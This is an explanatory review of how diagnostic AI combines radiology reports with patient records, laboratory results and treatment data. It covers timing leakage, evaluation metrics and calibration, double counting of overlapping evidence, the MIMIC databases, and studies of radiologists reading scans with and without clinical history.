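# Combining radiology reports with patient records, laboratory results and treatment histories in AI diagnosis: the evidence for gains, leakage and miscalibration

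## What is combined, when each piece is written, and how success is measured

Diagnostic AI systems use hospital data to estimate which disease a patient has, or how likely a particular disease is. Some use a single kind of data, such as a chest X-ray. Others combine several kinds, such as radiology reports (radiologists' written accounts of scans), laboratory results, treatment records and the rest of the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital file on a patient. Each kind of data is called a source here (research papers usually call it a "modality"), and combining several sources in one model is called fusion.

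Doctors routinely combine sources. Huang, Pareek and colleagues (2020), in *Fusion of medical imaging and electronic health records using deep learning*, give pneumonia as an example. A shadow on a chest X-ray points to pneumonia in a patient with a fever and a raised white blood cell count. In a patient with neither, a similar shadow may come from collapsed lung tissue, fluid in the lungs or cancer. A computer model may not gain from the extra data in the same way. The test is to compare it with the single-source baseline, the best model that uses only one of the sources. Many published comparisons combine the record with the image itself rather than the report, and their results may not hold for reports.

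### One patient in time order

In an invented example, a 68-year-old woman with heart failure arrives at an emergency department. At 14:05 a triage nurse records two days of breathlessness and cough, a temperature of 38.2 °C and low blood oxygen. Her EHR already holds notes, medicines and diagnosis codes from an admission last year. A doctor examines her and orders blood tests. A nurse draws the blood at 14:40, and the laboratory files the results at 15:25. Her white cell count is high, which suggests infection. Her level of BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain, is also high.

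At 14:45 the doctor requests a chest X-ray and types the indication (the reason for the scan), which lists heart failure, fever and cough, and possible pneumonia. A technician takes the image at 15:10. At 16:20 the radiologist dictates the findings (what is visible) and the impression (what it probably means). The report describes a patch at the base of the right lung that may be pneumonia, with fluid from heart failure as the alternative. The doctor orders an antibiotic at 16:35 and a nurse gives it at 17:05. The patient goes home on the fifth day with a discharge summary that names pneumonia. Hospital staff later read the signed notes and assign diagnosis codes for billing.

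A clinician could ask an AI for a diagnosis at any of these moments, and the available data differ each time.

| Moment of the question | What has come into existence | What is still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 14:10, after triage | Triage note, vital signs, last year's record | Blood results, indication, image, report |
| 14:50, scan requested | Also the indication, and the fact that the doctor ordered certain blood tests | Blood results, image, report |
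| 15:30, image taken but unread | Also the blood results and the image | Findings, impression, treatment order |
| 16:25, report finished | Also the findings and impression | Treatment order, discharge summary, codes |
| 17:10, treatment started | Also the antibiotic order and the dose given | Discharge summary, codes |
| After discharge | Everything | Nothing |

The later a model is asked for a diagnosis, the easier it is to give and the less useful it is. At 17:10, the antibiotic order already indicates what the doctor thinks. After discharge, a model can look up the diagnosis in the record. Leakage is the use, in training or testing, of information that contains the answer or would not exist when the model is actually used. It makes a model look more accurate than it will be on the ward. Report-label circularity is a form of leakage in which researchers extract the correct answers from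 the same report text that the model reads.

Real cases do not always follow this order. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) note in *MIMIC-CXR*, which describes a public collection of chest X-rays and their reports, that emergency and intensive care doctors often interpret a chest X-ray before a radiologist does, so the antibiotic may well come before the report.

Stored times can mislead too. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, describe hospital records in which a bedside measurement has two times, one for when it applied and one for when staff validated it. For the invented patient's blood test, the first time would be 14:40 and the second 15:25. A study that uses the earlier time gives its model the results 45 minutes before anyone had them. Bacterial cultures are a harder case, because clinicians usually receive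 interim results while the database keeps only the final interpretation.

### What each source holds, and its usual faults

The EHR contains both structured data, such as laboratory values, vital signs, medicines and codes, and free text. Mohsen, Ali and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence-based methods for fusion of electronic health records and imaging data*, count written medical reports as free text. A study described as combining "images and EHR" therefore may or may not include the radiology report, and the reader has to check.

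Clinical notes record the patient's history, the examination and the doctor's reasoning, but much of their text repeats earlier notes. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) found that 50.1% of all words in 104 million notes were duplicated from earlier notes. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) found that the copied share of trainee doctors' notes in one intensive care unit rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022. A single reviewer then checked the copied passages in 173 notes against drug records, orders and radiology reports, and found at least one error in 86% of the notes. Most of the errors were omissions. In one note, a doctor had copied "No new imaging" from two days earlier, although the patient had had two X-rays in the past 24 hours. A model given both that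 note and the X-ray reports would receive contradictory information, with the later date on the false statement.

Each laboratory result exists only because a clinician chose to order the test, so laboratory results are less objective than they look. In *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical patient whose doctor judges them stable and so doesn't order lactate, a blood test used in very sick patients. The data table still needs an entry, and analysts often fill the gap with a code such as −1. The code records only that the doctor did not order the test, but a model can learn from it, and the signal is strong. Shahin and colleagues cite earlier work in which the presence and timing of an order, regardless of the result, predicted three-year survival for most common tests. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian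 medicine*, a review, explains that hospitals draw routine blood in the early morning, so a test at an odd hour often means that somebody was worried. The review also reports that in some cases the hour of the order predicts death better than the result does. A model trained on such data partly learns the habits of the doctors who ordered the tests, and those habits differ between hospitals.

Treatment data record either the order or the dose that a nurse actually gave, and the two can differ. Treatment also alters later measurements, so a normal temperature on the second day may be due to the medicine. Diagnosis codes are convenient as correct answers for training because every admission has them, but coders assign them from the finished notes. A stay can have up to 39 codes in the records that Johnson and colleagues describe, and the order of the codes is only a rough guide to which diagnosis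 mattered most.

A chest X-ray report typically has an indication, a comparison (the earlier scans that the radiologist consulted), findings and an impression (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV-Note*). The indication belongs with the patient's history, because it contains nothing from the image. The findings and impression depend on the image, but the radiologist has also seen a brief summary of the patient's condition, the reason for the scan and any earlier images. Some reports also have an addendum, which researchers have to date separately. When a study says it gave a model "the report", this can mean the indication alone, the findings and impression, or the full text.

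Radiologists also hedge their findings. In *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,473 chest X-ray reports with 14,049 findings, of which 2,066 were worded tentatively. The most common markers were "or", "likely" and "may". Different phrases can express the same degree of doubt. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) treats "worrisome for" as equivalent to "concerning for", and "consistent with" as equivalent to "likely represents". Readers do not fully agree on what the phrases mean. Rabaey and colleagues showed six doctors 50 pairs of hedging phrases and asked which phrase in each pair expressed more certainty. The doctors' choices matched a ranking built by language models between 66% and 86% of the time. Hedging is especially common for pneumonia. In *CheXthought* (2026), a collection of readers' written reasoning about chest X-rays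 rather than clinical reports, 78.1% of the passages on pneumonia contained uncertain language, compared with 47.7% for a collapsed lung.

A finding that a report doesn't mention may also be either absent or merely unrecorded. For example, a radiologist who writes "congestive heart failure" may not mention the enlarged heart that usually goes with it. The standard labels for one large set of chest X-rays preserve this distinction. *Designing a computer-assisted diagnosis system for cardiomegaly detection and radiology report generation* explains that software scans the report text and marks each finding as positive, negative or ambiguous, or leaves it blank if the radiologist did not mention it. Researchers who turn the blanks into negatives are assuming that the patient did not have those findings.

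### Ways of combining the sources

Huang and colleagues define three kinds of fusion, which differ in the stage at which they combine the sources. Their review covers combining images with records, but the definitions apply equally well to report text. The invented patient at 16:25, when the blood results and the report both exist, can serve as an example.

In early fusion, a programmer converts every source into numbers and places them in one row: age 68, temperature 38.2, the white cell count, the BNP, and numbers that summarise the report's text. A single model then learns from thousands of such rows. A neural network may produce the text summary, but it stays fixed while the final model trains.

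Joint fusion removes that restriction by training the network that summarises the report together with the model that makes the prediction. The training procedure passes prediction errors back through both and adjusts them, so the text network can learn to keep details that matter only in combination with the blood results, such as whether the shadow is on one side or both.

Late fusion uses a separate model for each source and combines their outputs at the end. For example, if one model uses the report to estimate a 0.70 probability of pneumonia and another uses the blood results to estimate 0.50, the system can average them to 0.60. It can also use a weighted average, a vote or another small model. Because the final step receives only the two models' outputs, it cannot learn that a shadow on the X-ray means something different when the BNP is high. But late fusion handles a missing source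 easily. If the doctor never ordered the X-ray, the blood model can still produce a prediction, whereas early and joint fusion generally need something to fill the empty columns. Huang and colleagues say some specially designed joint models are an exception.

Other authors define these categories differently. Farhadizadeh, Weymann and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of challenges and proposed solutions in modeling multimodal data*, use "early" only for raw data joined without prior summarising, and "intermediate" for models that first learn a representation of each source. They count 7 early-fusion studies among 69, while Mohsen and colleagues, who follow the broader definition, count 22 among 34. The reviews cover different studies, but the difference in definitions probably explains part of the gap.

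Large language models have made a simpler method practical, in which all the sources are written out as text. The triage note, a line for each blood result, last year's diagnoses and the radiology report go into one document, and the model answers a question about it. This resembles early fusion because the sources are combined at the input, but researchers don't have to design fixed columns, and a scan that was never done adds no text. They do have to cut the document off at the right moment, or it will include the discharge summary. Because the model produces words, researchers who want a probability have to ask it for a number, read off the probability it assigns to the word "yes", or repeat the question many times and count the answers. These methods can give different figures for the same patient.

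### Reading the report or reading the image

Systems that read the report rely on the radiologist's judgement. By 16:25 an expert has looked at the invented patient's X-ray, found the patch and put pneumonia first. A model that reads this text and answers "pneumonia" has extracted the radiologist's conclusion without detecting the disease itself. If the radiologist overlooked a small tumour, the model cannot find it by reading the report. The radiologist also knew about the fever when dictating the impression, so the report already contains part of the patient's history, which a combined model may count twice.

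Systems that read the image have to find the patch themselves. They make their own errors, but they can run at 15:30, before any report exists, and can detect what the radiologist missed. To test whether blood results and history help, an image system should be compared with the image alone, and a report system with the radiologist's conclusions, which are usually a harder baseline to beat.

### Measuring success

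Suppose a model gives ten invented patients a probability of pneumonia, and three of them turn out to have it.

| Patient | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pneumonia | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no |

If the hospital treats any probability of 0.5 or more as an alarm, the model flags patients A to D. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, is two of three, or 67%. Specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the model does not flag, is five of seven, or 71%. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, is two of four, or 50%.

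Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same but only 10 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, the model flags about 7 of the 10 with pneumonia and 283 of the 990 without it, and its positive predictive value drops to about 2%.

AUROC does not require a threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table contains 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs. Patient A scores higher than all seven patients without the disease, C scores higher than six and E scores higher than five, so the AUROC is 18/21, or 0.86.

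AUPRC summarises positive predictive value, which computer scientists call precision, across all levels of sensitivity. One common way to calculate it is to go down the list from the highest probability and average the precision at each patient who has the disease. Here the precision is 1/1 at A, 2/3 at C and 3/5 at E, which averages 0.76. Guessing would score about 0.30, the share of patients who are ill, so an AUPRC means little unless the study also states how common the disease was. For rare conditions, AUPRC is more revealing than AUROC, because a large healthy group can produce many false alarms while the AUROC stays high.

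Both measures depend only on the order of the probabilities, not on whether they are right. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the patients to whom it gives a probability of 30% have the disease. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the probabilities, (1/N) × Σ(p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for disease and 0 for none. Lower scores are better. The score for the ten patients is 0.165, compared with 0.21 for a model that gave everyone 0.30. Better ranking can also lower the Brier score, so the score does not measure calibration alone.

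Expected calibration error (ECE) comes closer to doing so. It groups patients by stated probability and averages the gap between each group's mean probability and its observed frequency of illness, weighted by group size. Patients A to D have a mean probability of 0.75, and half are ill, a gap of 0.25. Patients E to J have a mean of 0.217, and one in six is ill, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is therefore 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.13. In a small sample, the result depends heavily on how patients are grouped. With a separate group for every distinct probability, the same ten patients give an ECE of 0.33.

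Dividing every probability in the table by ten leaves the order unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.86 and the AUPRC still 0.76. But the model's highest-ranked patient now has a predicted 9% chance of pneumonia, the ECE with the original two groups doubles to 0.26, and no patient reaches the 0.5 threshold. A combined model can therefore have a higher AUROC than its single-source baseline and still give doctors less well-calibrated probabilities.

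### The MIMIC databases

Much of the research on combined sources uses MIMIC, a family of public, de-identified databases from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) describe a release of the main database, *MIMIC-IV*, that covers about 364,600 patients seen between 2008 and 2022, with 546,028 hospital stays and 94,458 intensive care stays. MIMIC-IV-Note adds 331,794 discharge summaries and 2,321,355 radiology reports. MIMIC-CXR holds 377,110 chest X-ray images from 227,835 examinations, each with its report. Researchers can link a patient's records across these databases. The curators shifted all of a patient's dates by the same amount, which preserves the intervals between events, so researchers can rebuild a timeline like the one above.

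All the data come from one hospital and reflect how its staff place orders, treat patients and document care. The patients are also sicker than most. They entered the database through the emergency department or intensive care, and about 18% had at least one intensive care stay. In an earlier release, 11.6% of intensive care stays and 2.1% of all hospital admissions ended in death in hospital.

Johnson and colleagues warn that linking narrows the group further. MIMIC-CXR includes only people who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, so a doctor had already seen a reason to image the chest. A study of the linked data is therefore weak evidence about patients for whom nobody ordered an X-ray.

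MIMIC-IV-Note contains discharge summaries and radiology reports but no admission notes or daily progress notes. A researcher who wants a doctor's account of the patient's history as it stood when the scan was requested therefore has to extract it from the discharge summary, which the doctor wrote at the end of the stay, already knowing the diagnosis.

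## What a second source can add in theory, and how evidence gets counted twice

Adding a radiology report to a patient's record can improve diagnosis only if the report contains something about the disease that the record lacks. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty, makes this exact. Let Y be the disease (present or absent), E the record and R the report. The mutual information I(Y; E) is the average amount by which knowing the record reduces uncertainty about the disease. Its unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The chain rule for information splits the value of the two sources together into two parts:

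I(Y; E, R) = I(Y; E) + I(Y; R | E)

The last term is the report's added value, the further drop in uncertainty for someone who already has the record. It is zero if the report only repeats the record. A misleading report can have negative value for one patient, but the average over all patients is never negative, because an ideal reader can ignore a useless report. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, reach the same result from decision theory. They define a source's value as the reduction in the lowest achievable expected loss. This equals the mutual information when the loss is log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes most heavily.

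The value a report adds to another source can be smaller or larger than its value alone. *ICYM2I* (2025) divides the information in two sources into a shared part, a part unique to each source, and a complementary part that is available only when both are used together. The report adds its unique part and the complementary part. For example, BNP is weak evidence about pneumonia unless it is combined with an X-ray.

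A related theorem in *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (Chowdhury, Jahan and colleagues, 2026) shows that processing data cannot raise the best accuracy achievable from it. If a radiologist wrote a report using only the image and the record, a perfect model with the same image and record would gain nothing from the report. The report can still help because real image models are imperfect and radiologists often have information that the model lacks, such as what earlier scans looked like.

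### Why a trained model can still get worse

The guarantee applies to an ideal reader who knows the true probabilities, but a model has to estimate them from a limited number of patients. If researchers add 1,000 word counts from reports, none related to the disease, about 50 will still appear related to it by chance at the usual 5% significance level. A model that learns these coincidences will make errors on new patients.

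Chowdhury and colleagues compared models' accuracy with the best accuracy possible from the same data. They used survey data on 10,219 US adults, with no scans or reports, to predict a high HbA1c, a blood marker of diabetes. They estimated that the best achievable balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 71.1% from questionnaires, 71.5% from physical and laboratory measurements, and 76.2% from both. A neural network given both reached 57.2%, well below the estimated limit for either source alone. Its AUROC was 0.84, so it ranked people well but did poorly at turning the ranking into yes-or-no answers.

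A second source can also add noise. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, gave eight models a chest X-ray and accompanying text, then added as many as five invented reports of earlier scans, such as a knee X-ray or a brain MRI. With all five, the accuracy of LLaVA 1.5, a small open model, fell from 79% to 66%, while GPT-5's fell only from 86% to 84%. The test was harsher than adding ordinary irrelevant records, because the invented reports were normal whenever the current X-ray was abnormal and abnormal whenever it was normal, and one of them described an earlier chest X-ray.

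One source can also dominate training. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved this for a simplified form of joint fusion, which they call late fusion even though the networks train together. Each source has its own small network, and the model adds up their outputs. The network whose random starting weights better suit its source learns first. Once its predictions fit the training examples, little error remains for the other network to learn from. In an experiment with product images and descriptions, a network trained on the text alone beat the joint one. *SiMO* (2026) describes the same failure in object detection, where a model trained on laser and camera data did worse than one trained on laser data alone.

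Radiology reports seem likely to cause this problem because the impression may state the diagnosis. If the word "pneumonia" is in the report, a network can predict the diagnosis without learning much from the blood results. Restrepo and colleagues found a similar imbalance in already trained models. When they replaced a patient's text with text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18%, but replacing the image lowered it only to 82%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the paper describes the text as clinical history in some places and as the radiology report in others, and the correct answers came from the reports. The test may therefore involve report-label circularity.

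### Bayes' rule and double counting

Bayes' rule shows how overlap between sources should affect one patient's probability of disease. The rule is simplest with odds, which are the chance of having the disease divided by the chance of not having it. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times as common it is among patients with the disease as among those without it. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

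Suppose 10% of patients who arrive with a cough and breathlessness have pneumonia. A report that suggests pneumonia has a likelihood ratio of 6, and a high white cell count has a ratio of 3. The two are independent given the disease if, among patients with pneumonia and also among patients without it, the white cell count does not help to predict the report. In that case:

(1/9) × 3 × 6 = 2, which is a probability of 67%

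Now suppose the radiologist saw the white cell count before dictating and leaned towards pneumonia when it was high. Among patients with a high count, a report of pneumonia is then only 3 times as common in those who have the disease:

(1/9) × 3 × 3 = 1, which is a probability of 50%

A model that assumes independence still gives 67%, so it is overconfident by 17 percentage points. This error is called double counting, because the white cell count enters the estimate both directly and through the report.

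The table shows 1,000 invented patients who fit the second case.

| White cell count | Report suggests pneumonia | Patients with pneumonia | Patients without | True probability | Probability if assumed independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 45 | 45 | 50% | 67% |
| High | No | 15 | 135 | 10% | 13% |
| Normal | Yes | 15 | 45 | 25% | 25% |
| Normal | No | 25 | 675 | 3.6% | 2.4% |

Across all 1,000 patients, the report suggests pneumonia in 60% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't, so its overall likelihood ratio is still 6. A study of the report alone would not reveal the overlap. The AUROC would not reveal it either, because the false assumption leaves the four groups in the same order.

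Although the multiplication does harm, the report is still worth having. Alone, it provides 0.091 bits of information about pneumonia. For someone who already knows the white cell count, it adds 0.081 bits if the two are independent and 0.056 bits in the table's case.

Added information doesn't always change what a doctor does. If the hospital treats patients at a probability of 45% or more, neither a high count (25%) nor a positive report (40%) is enough to justify treatment alone, but together they are. For a patient with a high count, a negative report lowers the probability from 25% to 10%, but the doctor would not treat in either case. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, in general, a new source reduces errors only if it moves some patients across the decision threshold.

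Double counting occurs with ordinary medical tests too. *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis* examined five tests for a bacterial infection. A model that assumed the tests were independent predicted that 49 patients would be positive on all five, but 69 were. The assumption is common. *Evidence synthesis to inform model-based cost-effectiveness evaluations of diagnostic tests* reviewed 22 British technology assessments, 16 of which considered combinations of tests. Most of those 16 either assumed independence or did not discuss dependence. One reason, according to *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, is that researchers often have only studies that evaluated each test in isolation.

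The error grows with the number of overlapping sources. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites a standard formula for measurements that are equally precise and have normally distributed errors. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, then k measurements are worth k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. Three measurements with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5 independent ones, and three exact copies are worth one.

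People also count evidence twice. Amin and colleagues show mathematically that a doctor who treats an AI's advice as independent, when it rests partly on evidence the doctor already has, can do worse with informative advice than with none. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish this mistake from distrust of the AI. In their model, a radiologist who gives the AI too little weight still benefits from it, but one who ignores the overlap makes some decisions worse. The radiologists in their experiment made both mistakes.

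### Why dependence is normal in hospitals

The indication, or stated reason for the scan, is the first link between the record and the report. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* gives the example of a CT request for a young patient with "probable Crohn's disease" and a palpable mass. The radiologist may attribute a mass in the bowel to Crohn's and discount cancer. If so, a model that reads both the request and the report would find two mentions of Crohn's, although the second partly repeats the first.

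Earlier scans also link a report to the rest of the patient's record. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) compared the reports of 500 chest X-ray examinations with the votes of five radiologists who saw only the images. In 49 cases the report indicated fluid in the lung tissue that the image readers did not see, and in 65 cases the same was true of fluid around the lungs. This was partly because the reporting radiologists had earlier films and wrote phrases such as "decreased pulmonary edema" about traces too faint to identify from one image.

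The report also influences the rest of the record. Doctors choose further tests and treatments partly because of the report, and they copy its conclusion into their notes. For the invented patient in the emergency department, the impression, the antibiotic order and the discharge diagnosis all name or imply pneumonia, but much of their agreement comes from one radiologist's judgement at 16:20. Later radiologists read the old report too, and *Why we still miss breast cancers* lists overreliance on previous reports as a cause of missed tumours.

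### Which models can learn the overlap

The correct calculation multiplies the likelihood ratio for the blood result by the likelihood ratio for the report given that result. To estimate the second ratio, researchers need data from patients with a blood result, a radiology report and a known diagnosis.

Naive Bayes, which multiplies separately estimated ratios, cannot learn the overlap however much data it has. Late fusion with a fixed average cannot learn it either, and it can underestimate the probability instead of overestimating it. For a patient with a high count and a positive report, averaging 25% and 40% gives 32.5%, although the true probability is 50%. An average can never exceed the higher of its two inputs, even when two moderate pieces of evidence together make a strong case.

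Late fusion with a trained final step does better. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to radiologists' probabilities and those of an image-only AI. The combination had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone, though they appear to have tested the combination on the same cases they used to fit it. Such a step can estimate how much two scores overlap on average, but it can't identify the reason they overlap in a particular case, such as the radiologist having mentioned the white cell count in the report.

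Early and joint fusion can learn that too, because they estimate the probability of disease directly from both sources, without having to assume independence. They need enough patients with each combination of findings, and what they learn is specific to the hospital. Suppose a model is trained at a hospital where radiologists see blood results before dictating, then used at one where they don't. It would estimate a 50% probability of disease for patients whose true probability is 67%.

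A language model that reads all the sources as text usually hasn't been trained on the hospital's own outcomes, so it has to judge from the wording how much the sources overlap. Telling it to count each source once doesn't reliably prevent double counting. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on artificial cases with two sources, each of which supplied three reports that were right 65% of the time. The prompt stated how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other, which a hospital record doesn't normally do. When the reports' errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol still followed the instruction to count each source once almost perfectly, and their probabilities moved further from the correct ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 also got worse in that case but improved when the reports from each source were exact copies.

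### Whether the first reading should be made without the history

Having someone read the scan before seeing the history can limit double counting. *Creation and validation of a chest X-ray dataset with eye-tracking* did this for research, withholding the reason for the exam from a radiologist who read 1,083 chest X-rays, because history can narrow what a radiologist looks for and describes. A blind reading is easier to combine with the record, since its likelihood ratio does not already reflect the patient's fever or blood results. It also protects against a misleading exam request.

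The same argument applies to an AI second reader. If the radiologist and the AI both read "probable Crohn's disease" in the request first, their agreement only weakly confirms the diagnosis. An AI that sees only the image can still misread it in the same way as the radiologist, but the request cannot mislead the AI. Researchers Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol favour giving AI and radiologists separate roles instead of merging their work into one reading, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*.

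The case for giving radiologists the history first is that many images are ambiguous without it. Agarwal and colleagues describe a shadow that could be fluid, pus or blood, and say that a persistent cough makes infection more likely while its absence makes cancer more likely. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* attributes wrong decisions to incomplete request forms and advises radiologists to ask for the history when a diagnosis is difficult. In the chain rule, independence between the report and the record matters only through its effect on the total information, I(Y; E, R). A radiologist who knows the history may write a report that overlaps more with the record and still raises that total.

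The value of a report to a diagnostic system therefore depends largely on how the patient's history changed what the radiologist wrote. If a radiologist knows where the pain is and so notices a faint fracture, the report gains information that no later reader of the text could recover. If the radiologist would see the same shadow either way but writes "pneumonia" instead of "opacity" because of the fever, a system that already has the temperature gains nothing from the change in wording and may count the fever twice. Experiments have measured how history affects radiologists' overall accuracy, but better accuracy alone doesn't show which of these happened.

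A two-stage reading could keep both benefits. *Paediatric femur fractures*, which concerns suspected child abuse, suggests withholding some of the context until after a first objective assessment, as some forensic DNA laboratories do. Under this proposal, the radiologist would still know the child's age and the reported cause of the injury from the start, because these help show whether the fracture fits the story. The second stage would take extra time, and radiologists might cling to their first impression. The procedure is much easier with an AI, because a hospital can run the same model once with the history and once without, and neither run affects the other. By storing both answers, the hospital could see how much the history changed the conclusion.

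## Experiments with radiologists: reading scans with and without the clinical history

Since the 1960s, researchers have tested the value of clinical history by having radiologists read the same scans with and without it. The history is usually the reason for the scan, sometimes with symptoms, examination findings or laboratory results. The radiologist therefore combines the image with part of the patient's record before any report exists.

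### What the reviews found

Loy and Irwig (2004), in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, reviewed 16 articles in which the same readers read the same tests with and without clinical information. Eleven articles compared AUROCs, and five compared only sensitivity and specificity. Overall, accuracy improved with the information, and no article found a significant loss. In some cases sensitivity rose while specificity stayed about the same. The benefit was smaller in the ten articles that used patients' actual histories than in the six that used invented ones, perhaps because a researcher who already knows the abnormality writes a more helpful history than a busy doctor.

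In *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (2020), Castillo, Steffens and colleagues reviewed 20 studies from 1963 to 2019, 16 of which measured accuracy. Most had readers assess the same images twice with different amounts of information. The studies were of moderate quality, with a median score of 4 out of 9, and only three reported sensitivity and specificity.

| Study | What the history added | Sensitivity | Specificity |
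|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 1981 | A history that suggested the abnormality, in place of an unrelated one | 38% to 84% | Seemed to fall |
| Head CT for stroke, 2002 | A request that mentioned stroke | 38% to 52% | 89% to 96%, not significant |
| Foot X-rays, 2014 | A drawing that marked the painful spot | 67% to 73% | 93% to 94%, not significant |

The stroke result is the weakest evidence of the three because it compares different patients. Those whose doctors wrote "stroke" on the request may have had larger strokes that were easier to see.

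Precise information seems to help more than general background. In one study of injured limbs, accuracy rose from 72% to 80% when radiologists knew exactly where the patient was hurt. In another study, five radiologists read 247 chest X-rays and did no better with a general history. But six readers of brain CTs gained nothing from a precise detail, which side of the patient's body was weak.

A later review by Kehn Yapp and colleagues at the University of Sydney found 22 studies, according to Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?*. Performance improved in 15, did not change significantly in six and fell in one. The three reviews searched much of the same literature, so their totals should not be added.

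Recent experiments are small and their results are mixed. In *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography for pediatric tuberculosis* (2025), three experts read the X-rays of 75 children again after receiving limited clinical information. Sensitivity rose from 39% to 50% and specificity from 88% to 97%. In *Machine Learning Applied to Pre-Operative Computed-Tomography-Based Radiomic Features* (2024), clinical data did not reliably help three radiologists tell benign from malignant tumours of the uterus on CT. In *Preoperative Classification of Peripheral Nerve Sheath Tumors on MRI Using Radiomics* (2024), both radiologists did slightly worse with the clinical features. Their AUROCs fell from 0.79 to 0.75 and from 0.68 to 0.66, and most of the diagnoses they wrongly changed went from benign to malignant.

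### A crossover experiment in detail

Agarwal and colleagues also tested the effect of clinical history in the experiment where they found that radiologists double-count AI advice. In one part, which used a full crossover design, 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group each read chest X-rays of the same 60 patients from Stanford's hospital system under every condition.

Each radiologist read X-rays under four conditions: alone, with the patient's history, with an AI's predictions, and with both. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. In the first session, each radiologist read X-rays from all 60 patients, 15 under each condition. At least two weeks later, they read the same 60 again with the conditions reassigned. After four sessions, each radiologist had made 240 readings and seen every patient under all four conditions.

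This rotation matters because readers may improve with practice or remember a case. In the tuberculosis study, the informed reading always came second, so practice could explain part of the gain. The same is true of a 1997 experiment that *Radiology reporting* describes. Five radiologists read first without the history and then with it five months later, and their accuracy rose from 77% to 80%. *Systematic review* (2012), on bias in imaging studies, found no evidence that memory of earlier readings distorts results, but it found only 12 relevant studies in all.

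For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of several abnormalities with a slider. The main analysis covered two broad ones, a shadow in the lungs and an abnormal outline of the heart or central chest. The reference standard came from five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai, who saw both the X-ray and the history. An abnormality counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%.

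Agarwal and colleagues pooled this part with two other designs, for 227 radiologists in total. The history reduced the average gap between a radiologist's probability and the reference standard by 4%, from 0.226 to 0.217. The reduction was statistically significant, but two of the paper's checks weaken the evidence for it.

The measured benefit of the history depends on the reference standard. The Mount Sinai experts had read the history, so a radiologist who read it too might agree with them more often even if it misled everybody. When Agarwal and colleagues used a consensus of participants who had seen the history as the standard, the benefit grew to 0.014. When they used a consensus of participants who had seen only the X-ray, it disappeared. That second standard is biased the other way, because it misses whatever the history correctly reveals. A biopsy or other definitive test would be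 better, but most chest abnormalities have no such test, and doctors perform the available ones only on selected patients.

The other check concerns the measure. About 15% of the reference answers were positive, and when disease is that uncommon, giving lower probabilities reduces the average gap even if a reader is no better at telling ill patients from healthy ones. A reader who gave every patient 20% would have a gap of 0.29, and one who gave every patient 10% would have a gap of 0.22. After Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the radiologists' probabilities to match observed frequencies, the benefit of history shrank to 0.002, with a standard error of 0.003. The experiment is therefore good evidence that history moves radiologists towards the opinion of informed experts, but weak evidence that it helps them separate the ill from the healthy.

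### When the history misleads

In the 1981 chest X-ray study in the table, by Peter Doubilet and a colleague, all nine false positives were findings that the history had suggested.

In a 1993 experiment, four radiologists read 50 ambiguous chest X-rays of children, some of whom had bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways. They read each X-ray once with a true history and once with a false one. A false history of bronchiolitis led them to report significantly more signs of disease on normal X-rays, but the history made no significant difference on X-rays of children who had bronchiolitis. In the text of their review, Castillo and colleagues list this study among those that found an improvement, but their table records a slight fall in overall performance.

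Real requests can also mislead radiologists. In a study of 50 CT cases from 2000, the request contained wrong information in five, and the reports became less accurate in three of those. In a larger study that compared the requests for 315 CT and MRI scans with the doctors' notes, 43% of the requests were judged to have missing or conflicting information that could have affected the interpretation.

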